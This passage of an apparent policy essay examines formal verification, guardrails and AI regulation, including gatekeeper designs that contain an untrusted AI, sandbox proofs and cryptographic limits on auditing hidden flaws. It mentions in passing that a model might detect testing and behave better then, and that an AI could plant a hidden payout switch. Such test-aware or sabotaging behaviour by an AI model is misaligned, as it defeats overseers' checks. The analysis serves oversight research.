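However, they overstate what a guarantee of stopping achieves when they write that it also makes other properties decidable. A program could take a number $n$, run some program $T$ for $n$ steps, and print "harm" if $T$ has stopped by then and "fine" if it hasn't. This program always stops, but deciding whether any $n$ makes it print "harm" means deciding whether $T$ ever stops, which is the halting problem. A rule based on their proposal would therefore have to limit the size of the inputs as well. Real chatbots have such a limit, so the argument is easy to repair, but there would still be an enormous number of cases to check.

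### A Gödel argument against guardrails

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, December 2025) uses Gödel's theorem to reach a more pessimistic conclusion about guardrails, the filters and rules that determine which prompts a chatbot will process. Its main theorem is that for every checker there is some truth about the forbidden prompts that the checker can't verify. Vassilev, who works at the US standards institute NIST, concludes that some harmful prompts will get past any policy.

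The proof follows one that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. It concerns statements of the form "every program that outputs the prompt $x$ is longer than $n$ bits". There are finitely many programs of up to $n$ bits but infinitely many forbidden prompts, so the statement is true for most of them. Suppose the checker could verify a proof of it for some $x$, with $n$ equal to one million. A search program could then go through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until it found such a proof, and print the $x$ it applies to. The search program would need 20 bits for the number $n$ and perhaps 10,000 for fixed instructions. A program of about 10,020 bits would then output $x$, contradicting the proven statement that any such program is longer than a million bits. So the checker can't verify the statement for any $x$, although it is true for most.

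This is a valid argument about the length of programs, but a guardrail only has to decide whether a prompt is forbidden. Suppose a policy forbids every prompt that contains the word "bomb". Infinitely many prompts contain it, so the theorem applies, yet a one-line filter enforces the policy perfectly. The theorem therefore doesn't show that harmful prompts must get through.

Vassilev also gives a version for real chatbots, which accept only prompts up to a certain length. Its proof has two cases, and in one of them the statement that the checker can't verify is false. A correct checker doesn't verify false statements, so this case shows no limitation.

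The word filter is a bad policy because it blocks a history student and lets through anyone who uses a synonym. Vassilev describes this problem well in a separate discussion of ambiguity in language, and recommends that developers keep looking for new harmful prompts and updating their guardrails. This advice is sensible and does not depend on Gödel's results.

Arguments of this type still appear. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI*, from 2026, uses Gödel and Turing to argue that sufficiently powerful AI will be unpredictable. A lawyer who meets such an argument can ask whether the regulation requires anyone to answer the undecidable question. Cryptographers have a better case for pessimism. They have proved, under standard assumptions, that some hidden flaws can escape any realistic audit of a finished model, and that some harmful requests can get past any filter much weaker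 than the model. These results are a reason to regulate how developers build models as well as how they test them.

### World model, specification, verifier

If nobody can check arbitrary systems, a regulator can require developers to build systems that come with a proof. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out how this might work. The 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, as well as Clark Barrett, who helped to write Reluplex. They propose three components:

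1. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings.
2. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
3. A verifier produces a proof that anyone can check, or a bound on the probability of failure, showing that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

The proofs about ACAS Xu had no world model, so they covered the networks' instructions but not whether aircraft would collide. A proof that includes a world model can also cover such outcomes.

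Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to carry the burden of proof once a system's capabilities or risks exceed some threshold. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but engineers with better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. They also note that users got around ChatGPT's safety measures within a day of its release, although OpenAI had tested it for months.

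A guarantee in their sense can be weaker than a complete proof. They rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for a person to read. Standardised tests are at level 2 and automated searches for failures at levels 4 and 5. They consider a guarantee strong only at level 8 or above, where the verifier can at least calculate how much it has not yet covered.

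### A water tank

Suppose an AI system decides when to pump water into a town's tank, which holds 1,000 cubic metres. The system uses forecasts of the weather and electricity prices, and nobody understands exactly how it reaches its decisions. Each minute, it chooses an amount $u$ to pump in. The specification is that the tank must never overflow.

The world model needs only a few facts. If the tank contains $L$ cubic metres and the town uses an amount $d$ during the next minute, the new level is

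$$L' = L + u - d, \qquad d \ge 0.$$

The level sensor gives a reading $m$ that differs from $L$ by at most 2. The model leaves $d$ completely open, so nobody has to predict when people will take showers. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend handling human behaviour this way, by allowing for a range of possibilities and requiring the proof to cover all of them.

An engineer installs a simple program, a gatekeeper, between the AI system and the pump. It lets the system pump an amount $u$ only if $m + 2 + u \le 1000$, and otherwise keeps the pump off. If the pump runs, the new level is at most $L + u$, which is at most $m + 2 + u$ and therefore at most 1,000. If the pump is off, the level can't rise. So a tank that isn't overfull at the start never overflows. The proof works for any AI system, including one that tries to flood the town.

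Overflow is still possible if the world model is wrong. The valve could stick open, the sensor could fail, or rain could leak in through the roof. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ in each minute, Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the specification holds for $n$ minutes with probability at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

With $\epsilon$ at one in a million, this is 99.9% for a day but only 59% for a year of 525,600 minutes. To guarantee 99.9% for a year, $\epsilon$ has to be below about one in 525 million. No proof can establish that figure, since it depends on valves, sensors and roofs. By the $3/n$ rule, engineers would need about 3,000 years of operation without a failure, such as 3,000 similar tanks running for one year. Collecting that record is feasible for valves, which stay the same for decades, but an AI system may change every few months. The proof is valuable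 because engineers no longer have to test the AI system for overflow.

The specification is also incomplete, because an AI system that never pumps would satisfy it and leave the town without water. The engineer would have to add a minimum level, and probably a requirement about water quality, and could still forget something. The list is short for a tank, but Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a robust specification for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice would need a very detailed model of the world, and that people disagree about what counts as harm.

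### Can anyone model the world?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that the proposal will fail for the threats that matter most, because mathematical proofs are about symbols rather than the physical world. Before the rover Perseverance landed on Mars in 2021, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to check its software for internal errors, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes only about 20% of the failure risk to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

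Safety is even harder to prove in biology. Dickson considers a machine that makes DNA and comes with a proof that its products can't harm anyone. Predicting what an unknown virus would do to a person, Dickson argues, would require simulating a human body, with about 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022 a leading research group simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. The simulation would also need data about the body's starting state. A team at Google mapped a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so a whole brain at the same resolution would take about 1.4 million petabytes. Hatfield-Dodds argues similarly in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, that such a proof would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

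Steve Omohundro, who wrote *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) with Tegmark and has also co-written with Dalrymple, has replied that nobody needs to simulate a body. A biosafety board could draw up a list of permitted DNA sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine can't make anything else. This turns a question about biology into one about a machine, much as the gatekeeper turned a question about the AI system into one about a pump. Researchers who need a new sequence would have to wait for the board to approve it, but a regulator could realistically require this method.

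The two sides are partly discussing different claims. One of the easier examples in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is DNA machines that provably can't make certain pathogens, and Omohundro's list would achieve that. But Dickson also quotes a more ambitious passage from the same paper, about proving that the risk of harmful applications stays below a set limit. The objections about cells and brains apply to this second claim.

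Omohundro also argues that physicists already know the laws behind everything in ordinary human experience, and that engineers have good models based on those laws. This doesn't answer Dickson's point about data. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves write that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells.

They have a more general reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model. An AI system that could seriously endanger humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so the world must be predictable enough for such plans, and therefore for a good world model. This seems too optimistic. A burglar needs only one unlocked window, while proving that a house is secure requires checking every window, door and chimney. An AI system could likewise know enough to make one plan succeed when nobody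 knows enough to rule out all harmful plans.

They add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to prefer a proof with stated assumptions to a vague assurance. In the tank example, an inspector can read the assumptions and ask when somebody last tested the valve.

Dickson's last objection, the most relevant to enforcement, is that even if a proof is correct, a buyer may not know whether it describes the machine in front of them. Someone could have altered the circuits or installed different software, and a person who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the system at all. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that erases its secret keys when it detects tampering, so that an altered machine can't pass as the original. Dickson thinks proofs would also require continuous physical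 inspection, which leading AI companies are unlikely to accept. But a legislature doesn't need their consent, and some of them have become more willing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would place outside evaluators inside the laboratories.

Finding proofs is a smaller obstacle than it was in 2024. Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI to take over much of the specialised work, and Dickson agreed that AI would probably help with proofs, but not soon with models and specifications. Now that AI has settled two well-known conjectures, in October 2026, finding proofs will probably become the easy part. People will still have to decide what to prove and find out how the physical system behaves, such as whether a valve sticks.

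### The UK programme changes course

The main public attempt to put the proposal into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that Dalrymple designed. ARIA originally planned to build an AI gatekeeper to understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. It hoped for the kind of quantitative guarantees people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation. One part of the programme would develop a language for world models, specifications and proofs, another would use machine learning to build the models and train verifiable systems, and a third would apply the results.

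In 2025 the agency cancelled the machine-learning part while it was still choosing who would carry it out (ARIA, 2025). At the same time, it widened the work on tools from systems that control physical equipment to the verification of software and hardware more generally.

ARIA revised its plan in May 2026. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme now concentrates on the tools and on using them for cybersecurity, in response to "the rapid advance of frontier AI capabilities". As an example, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* mentions an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, a job that would have taken people an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. The agency now wants large numbers of AI agents to use its tools to produce verified work.

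The change moves ARIA's programme towards problems where Dickson's objections are weakest, though ARIA didn't say that he was right, and the new plan still mentions physical applications such as balancing an electricity grid. To prove that a program never reveals a password to someone who hasn't logged in, an engineer needs a model of the program and of what an attacker can send to it, both of which already consist of symbols. The proof covers only one of several routes of attack, since faulty or compromised hardware could still reveal the password.

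Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on the safety of AI itself. Companies will keep building general-purpose systems, and a developer who offered only verified tools would have trouble competing. Omohundro replies that a powerful AI could solve any problem people want solved by taking a formal description of the problem and returning a solution with a proof. This is plausible for a sorting program or a bridge, but people also ask chatbots for things like condolence letters, and nobody has a formal description of a good one.

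The change at ARIA means regulators shouldn't expect this programme to produce a ready-made quantitative guarantee for general-purpose AI soon, though it may give them better tools for checking the software around the AI.

### What frontier developers have to show

No major rule for the most capable models requires a proof of safety. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce the risks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, elaborates on these duties. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to defining in advance which risks they will accept, testing their models with state-of-the-art methods, leaving a safety margin, and reporting the results to the Commission's AI Office. Each company chooses its own thresholds for acceptable risk and has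 to justify them, as a provider must under Article 15.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and they must report critical safety incidents to the state. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation, such as ignoring their own framework. The law doesn't set a level of safety that a model must reach.

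Amodei's proposals go further. They include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. These measures would give evaluators more access and time, but most of the evidence would still come from tests.

Tests provide weaker evidence about a general-purpose model than about the weld classifier. Stanovsky and colleagues' claim that benchmarks can't show how a model will behave in future was too strong for welds but is convincing here, because nobody can randomly sample next year's requests to a chatbot. Users find new purposes for the model, and its success changes what they ask. Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar example about driverless cars. Other drivers may become more aggressive around the cars once they are used to them, and the safety record from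 earlier years would then no longer apply. A model might also detect when it is being tested and behave better then.

A further problem is that a persistent attacker may defeat even a model with a perfect test score. Suppose a model refuses all 3,000 harmful requests in a test. If the requests are a fair sample, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 such requests would succeed. But if the true rate is just below that limit and attempts are independent, someone who makes 3,000 attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

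Since neither tests nor proofs are sufficient alone, a regulator can ask for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes formal verification among the types of evidence, along with expert judgement. For a proof, it recommends checking that the reasoning is sound, that the verification tool is qualified for the job, that the proof covers the critical properties, and that the verified model corresponds to the system in use. The last check would have caught the rounding errors in verified networks, and Dickson considers it the hardest.

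A legislator who wants to require proofs from frontier developers could start with the software that limits what an AI agent can do. Companies often test new agents on a closed network. A rule could require a proof that the software controlling this network allows connections only to machines on a stated list. The specification is short, the proof doesn't depend on the model's weights, and the company wouldn't need a new proof for each new model. Inspectors would need to confirm that the company is running the verified software and that the machines on the list can't themselves connect to the internet. The agent could still do damage through a connection that the list allows, so the company would also have to justify every machine on it.

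## How mathematicians take part in the policy debate

Legislators can require such a proof only if they know it is feasible, and few of them can judge that themselves. Mathematicians can tell them through magazine articles, briefings for parliaments, standards committees, publicly funded research and jobs at AI companies. So far, mathematicians have mostly used these routes to ask for research money and a say in decisions, and have seldom explained a particular theorem to the people who write the rules.

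### Articles, briefings and committees

Two articles published in *TIME* magazine in 2026 addressed the general public. In August, Shafto, Ono and Kominers (2026) wrote in *What Happens When the World is Run on Code No One Understands?* that mathematical verification must become a national mission. Ken Ono had joined Axiom, a start-up that develops AI to write machine-checked proofs, in late 2025, so a national programme could also benefit his employer. In November, Tsimerman (2026) argued more broadly in *We Don’t Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help* that mathematics is a way to understand a technology rigorously. Jacob Tsimerman had won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in July.

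The American Mathematical Society has addressed Congress directly, using a white paper by Carlsson and Saxe (2024), *Harnessing the Power of Artificial Intelligence with Mathematics*, to prepare a one-page summary for its members. The white paper opens with the example of a Tesla that read a "35" speed limit sign as "85" after someone lengthened the middle stroke of the 3. This is a good example for a busy reader, though the details are slightly wrong. The white paper attributes the misreading to algorithms built for Tesla's Autopilot, but researchers at the security company McAfee did the experiment in 2020 with a 2016 car that used a camera system from another company, Mobileye.

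The second example is a recruiting tool that Amazon scrapped because it was biased against women. Carlsson and Saxe suggest that Amazon might have been able to remove the bias if it had understood the tool's inner workings. A member of Congress would have learned more from the theorem about risk scores, which applies to hiring too. If the share of suitable applicants in the data differs between men and women, somebody has to choose which measure of fairness an imperfect tool should meet, however well its makers understand it, and Congress could make that choice.

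The white paper cites no limitation theorem. It asks for more experimental work in mathematics, direct access to real data, and money from agencies other than the National Science Foundation. A committee that allocates research funds could act on these requests, but they don't help anyone drafting a robustness duty. Its most useful request for regulators is to involve mathematicians while others are still formulating the problem, because once a committee has set its thresholds, mathematicians can only use a theorem to explain why no product passes.

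In *Who Will Lead Mathematical AI?* (2026), Helmut Hofer of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton worries that mathematicians will be involved too late. If officials believe that AI can do all the mathematics, they may invite mathematicians only after making the important decisions. Hofer's example is the Genesis Mission, a US Department of Energy programme for AI research. Japan reportedly joined on condition that AI for mathematics be a priority, which suggests to Hofer that somebody had to insist on it. He calls this speculation, and the example is about research priorities, so it is weak evidence about how officials write safety rules.

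Experts on standards committees write the definitions used in the standards. Arnault Ioualalen, a computer scientist, led work on the ISO/IEC series about the robustness of neural networks. He runs Numalis, a French company that sells software for verifying such networks. Committees depend heavily on experts whose employers have a commercial reason to pay for their time, and mathematicians at universities could balance their influence.

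Mathematicians can also take part through publicly funded research, though this route is slower. Higham, who thinks the AI Act's requirements may be impossible to meet, has a European grant for research on stable AI. The Royal Society helped fund the 2022 theorem by Colbrook, Antun and Hansen that certain networks exist but no algorithm can find them. Governments that fund such theorems still need someone to explain them in plain language, often a university press office.

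### What a press release left out

The University of Cambridge announced the 2022 theorem with a headline about a mathematical paradox that shows the limits of AI. Several claims in the press release are broader than the theorem.

| Press release | What Colbrook and colleagues proved |
|---|---|
| AI "generally suffers from inherent limitations" | The limit applies to certain image-reconstruction problems that they constructed for the proof. |
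| For some problems, good networks exist but "no algorithm can produce such a network" | No algorithm can find a network correct to $K$ digits with probability above one half. An algorithm can find one correct to $K-1$ digits. |
| No amount of training data helps | This is true for $K$ digits. For $K-2$ digits, a fixed number of examples is enough. |
| AI is reliable only "in specific areas, using specific methods" | Stable and accurate networks can be built under certain conditions. The theorem doesn't show that AI is unreliable everywhere else. |
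| Many AI systems don't know when they are making mistakes | The theorem doesn't address this. |

The press release's most important omission is the number of digits, $K$. With $K$ = 6, algorithms can get the error down to 0.00001, which no radiologist could see. With $K$ = 3, the achievable error rises to 0.01, or about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. A health official who reads only the press release can't tell whether the limit affects patients or just the sixth decimal place.

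The press release also treats two different problems as one. It calls instability the "Achilles' heel of modern AI" and presents the theorem as the explanation. But the theorem is about algorithms that can't find an accurate enough network, and an inaccurate network isn't necessarily unstable. The press release's examples, disease diagnosis and self-driving cars, are also different tasks from the one in the theorem.

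The researchers' statements in the press release are more careful than its opening paragraphs. Colbrook says that algorithms can't exist "for certain problems". Antun explains that nobody can get perfect information about the data, which is a fair summary of why the proof works. The press release mentions that the researchers have a theory of when trustworthy networks are possible, but it doesn't mention that they built one, called FIRENET.

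The press release could have described the theorem more accurately in two sentences: "For some specially constructed imaging problems, a network accurate to six digits exists, but no algorithm can reliably find it. Algorithms can find one that is accurate to five." As written, it could lead an official to either of two opposite conclusions that the theorem doesn't support: that hospitals shouldn't use neural networks to reconstruct images, or that a manufacturer can't be blamed for an unstable product because stability is impossible.

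### Theorems in official reports

Some theorems have reached government publications without promotion by a press office. In March 2025 the US standards institute NIST published AI 100-2, a report that classifies attacks on machine learning and the defences against them. Its first author is Apostol Vassilev, who later published the Gödel argument about guardrails. One of the results cited in the report's passage on the theoretical limits of robustness is useful to regulators because it concerns detecting attacks, which the AI Act lists among its cybersecurity measures.

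The result is a 2022 theorem by the computer scientist Florian Tramèr. It concerns a system that labels unaltered photographs correctly. If someone changes each colour value in a photograph by up to 8 grey levels, the system either still labels it correctly or rejects it as manipulated. Tramèr showed how to turn this system into a classifier that never rejects a photograph and still labels it correctly after changes of up to 4 levels.

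When the classifier receives a photograph, it searches the versions within 4 levels of it until the system accepts one, then copies that version's label. The search always succeeds because the original photograph is within 4 levels of the altered one. The version it finds is at most 4 + 4 = 8 levels from the original, so its label is correct.

The search would take far too long to be a practical defence, but it shows that a good detector can exist only if a robust classifier exists too. Researchers have tried for years to build very robust classifiers without success. If a company says its detector stops 95% of attacks of up to 8 levels, and no known classifier comes close to 95% at 4 levels, an authority should examine the company's tests closely.

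NIST also cites a 2022 theorem by Fang and colleagues on detecting inputs that don't come from the source a system was trained on. Reliable detection can be impossible if the training source and another source can produce the same input. For example, a weld inspection system trained on photographs of a company's own pipeline can't distinguish them from photographs of a competitor's pipeline if the two look the same.

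NIST concludes from such results that defences are limited and that the field needs more research. It doesn't conclude that robust AI is impossible or that governments should ban fragile systems. This seems right, since Tramèr's theorem connects two difficult tasks without proving either impossible.

Based on experience, the 2025 International AI Safety Report found no clear winner between attack and defence. An inevitability theorem whose assumptions fitted real systems would have implied that attackers win. In their survey, Bastounis and colleagues use the report's finding to show that resilience is hard to achieve in practice, then turn to theorems to explain why. This order also suits a policy audience, because an official can understand a failed defence without first checking the assumptions of a proof.

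### A Fields medallist joins OpenAI

Mathematicians who work inside a company can see systems that outsiders can't. Tsimerman announced a move to OpenAI's safety team at a press conference on 23 July 2026, hours after receiving the Fields Medal for work on the André–Oort conjecture, which connects geometry and number theory. According to Cohen's *The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI* (2026), Tsimerman is on leave from the University of Toronto and wants to apply the formal language and verification methods of mathematics to AI.

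Tsimerman had co-written a paper the year before that classified the ways AI could kill most or all of humanity. *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* (2026), an article on the Canadian news site BetaKit, reports that Tsimerman made the move because he considers AI safety the most important question of our time and a machine-learning laboratory the best place to work on it. The day after the announcement, Tsimerman also told Understanding AI, for its article *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, that the publicity was a chance to direct people into AI safety.

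*Zukunft der Mathematik*, in the German magazine Spektrum, reported harsh criticism of the decision. One mathematics professor, speaking anonymously to Coda Story, called it "a dick move". Joshua Grochow of the University of Colorado Boulder raised a more substantial concern about AI companies in general. Grochow thinks they use mathematics as advertising, because people will believe that models can solve everything if they can solve the intellectually hardest problems. A company that hires a Fields medallist for its safety team gets similar publicity, whatever the medallist achieves there.

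Joining a company may make a mathematician's advice less trustworthy, because the employer may influence which proofs are published. Others can still check each published proof, which is correct or incorrect regardless of who paid for it. But suppose a company's mathematicians prove ten theorems about its safeguards, three of which show serious weaknesses, and the company publishes only the other seven. All seven are correct, but together they make the safeguards look stronger than they are. A regulator should therefore ask for everything the company has found, as medicines agencies do when they require manufacturers to submit unfavourable trials.

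There is some evidence that employees can still support restrictions in public. A few days after the announcement, Tsimerman welcomed an open letter in which employees of AI companies asked the US to create the means to pause or slow AI development. That doesn't show what would happen if an employee's findings threatened a particular product.

When OpenAI approached other mathematicians about an external advisory board in 2026, they created an independent group instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Nobody pays its nine members for this work, and the Institute for Advanced Study provides technical support. Martin Hairer, a member and 2014 Fields medalist, writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026) that the members have signed nothing that limits their public statements, apart from confidentiality requirements.

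The group deals with how companies publish mathematical results, not with whether AI is safe. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards* (2026) reports that, on the day the group was announced, OpenAI said an internal model had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and more than 100 other open problems. Eight days later, after more than 600 mathematicians had replied to a survey, AGMAI published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which asked companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that other scientists can't use, though the group has no power to make them stop.

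A similar group could still be useful for safety. If a developer says it has proved that an AI agent can't leave a closed network, independent mathematicians could read the proof under a confidentiality agreement and publish their verdict and the proof's assumptions. A regulator would need the power to require this review, because a company with a weak proof wouldn't volunteer for it.

Some mathematicians reject both employment and advisory work. Max Weinreich of the City University of New York argues that mathematicians should use their intellectual authority to oppose the development of AI. Ila Varma of the University of Toronto believes they may be able to use their status to resist the companies' influence. She co-organised a petition to boycott the congress where Tsimerman received the medal, mainly because of the war in Iran and the risks to visiting academics. More than 2,600 people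 signed it.

Weinreich and Tsimerman disagree about almost everything, but both think mathematicians' prestige can influence the public. Legislators should be careful with that prestige, because they can't check most proofs and it is natural for them to trust a famous name. A medal for number theory isn't evidence that someone understands hospitals or product law. Legislators can ask any mathematician, famous or not, which assumptions the theorem makes and who has checked that they hold for the product.

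### Should verification come first?

Shafto and colleagues want a national effort on verification, but a government could spend the same money on inspectors, test laboratories and complaints offices. Suppose a state has AI rewrite the software that pays unemployment benefits, producing a million lines of code that nobody has read. A proof could show that the program always pays exactly the amount in the written formula. If the formula doesn't account for people who worked in two states, the program will underpay all of them even though the proof is correct. A complaints office would probably discover the problem within weeks.

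But suppose the AI or a dishonest contractor has hidden a switch that pays out a fortune for one particular ten-digit claim number. A tester who tries a million random numbers has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it, and nobody will complain about being overpaid. A proof that every payment follows the formula would rule out the switch. Verification therefore deserves priority where someone can write down the whole requirement and an attacker might exploit a single exception. For most other failures, testing and complaints should come first, because people learn from what goes wrong what the requirement should have been.

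The two kinds of spending also depend on each other. NIST's AI 100-2 says that formal methods are so costly and complex that they are used mostly in fields where regulations require them. Cheaper proofs from AI may change this, but a company still has little reason to publish a specification that could embarrass it unless an authority requires it. Without such an authority, a verification programme might produce excellent tools that only careful companies use.

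### The Harvard summit

Mathematicians' recent joint statements are mostly about the future of their own profession. The Leiden Declaration, which grew out of a September 2025 conference, includes recommendations to policymakers, but its purpose is to preserve the values of mathematical research. Harvard University's mathematics centre, CMSA, brought together 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry on 22 and 23 October 2026. Only one of the ten main recommendations in its *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) mentions AI safety. That recommendation is for universities, companies and government agencies to build lasting partnerships, "guided by the mathematics community", to advance discovery, human understanding and AI safety.

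A regulator can do little with this recommendation because it names no test, standard or legal duty. It also doesn't explain why mathematicians should guide safety work. Mathematicians are well qualified to work out what follows from a specification, but doctors, pilots and the public know more about what it should contain.

The summit's advice on careers may matter more for regulation. Harvard CMSA acknowledges that mathematics departments have judged people mainly by the theorems they prove. A young mathematician who spends a year helping a standards committee define robustness may therefore lose a job to someone who spent that year proving a theorem. The summit recommends that departments reward people who can communicate well with lawmakers, funding agencies and the public, and that they offer flexible leave and joint appointments with government agencies and companies.

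The summit also took the position that mathematicians should answer for the claims in their papers, even if a computer or an AI has checked the proofs. A law could apply the same principle to companies, so that a manufacturer remains liable for a verified product if the specification was wrong.

The advice on careers could still affect the AI Act if departments follow it soon. The European standard on robustness is at an early enough stage that a mathematician who took leave in early 2027 could help decide which changes to an input the standard covers and how a laboratory should measure them.
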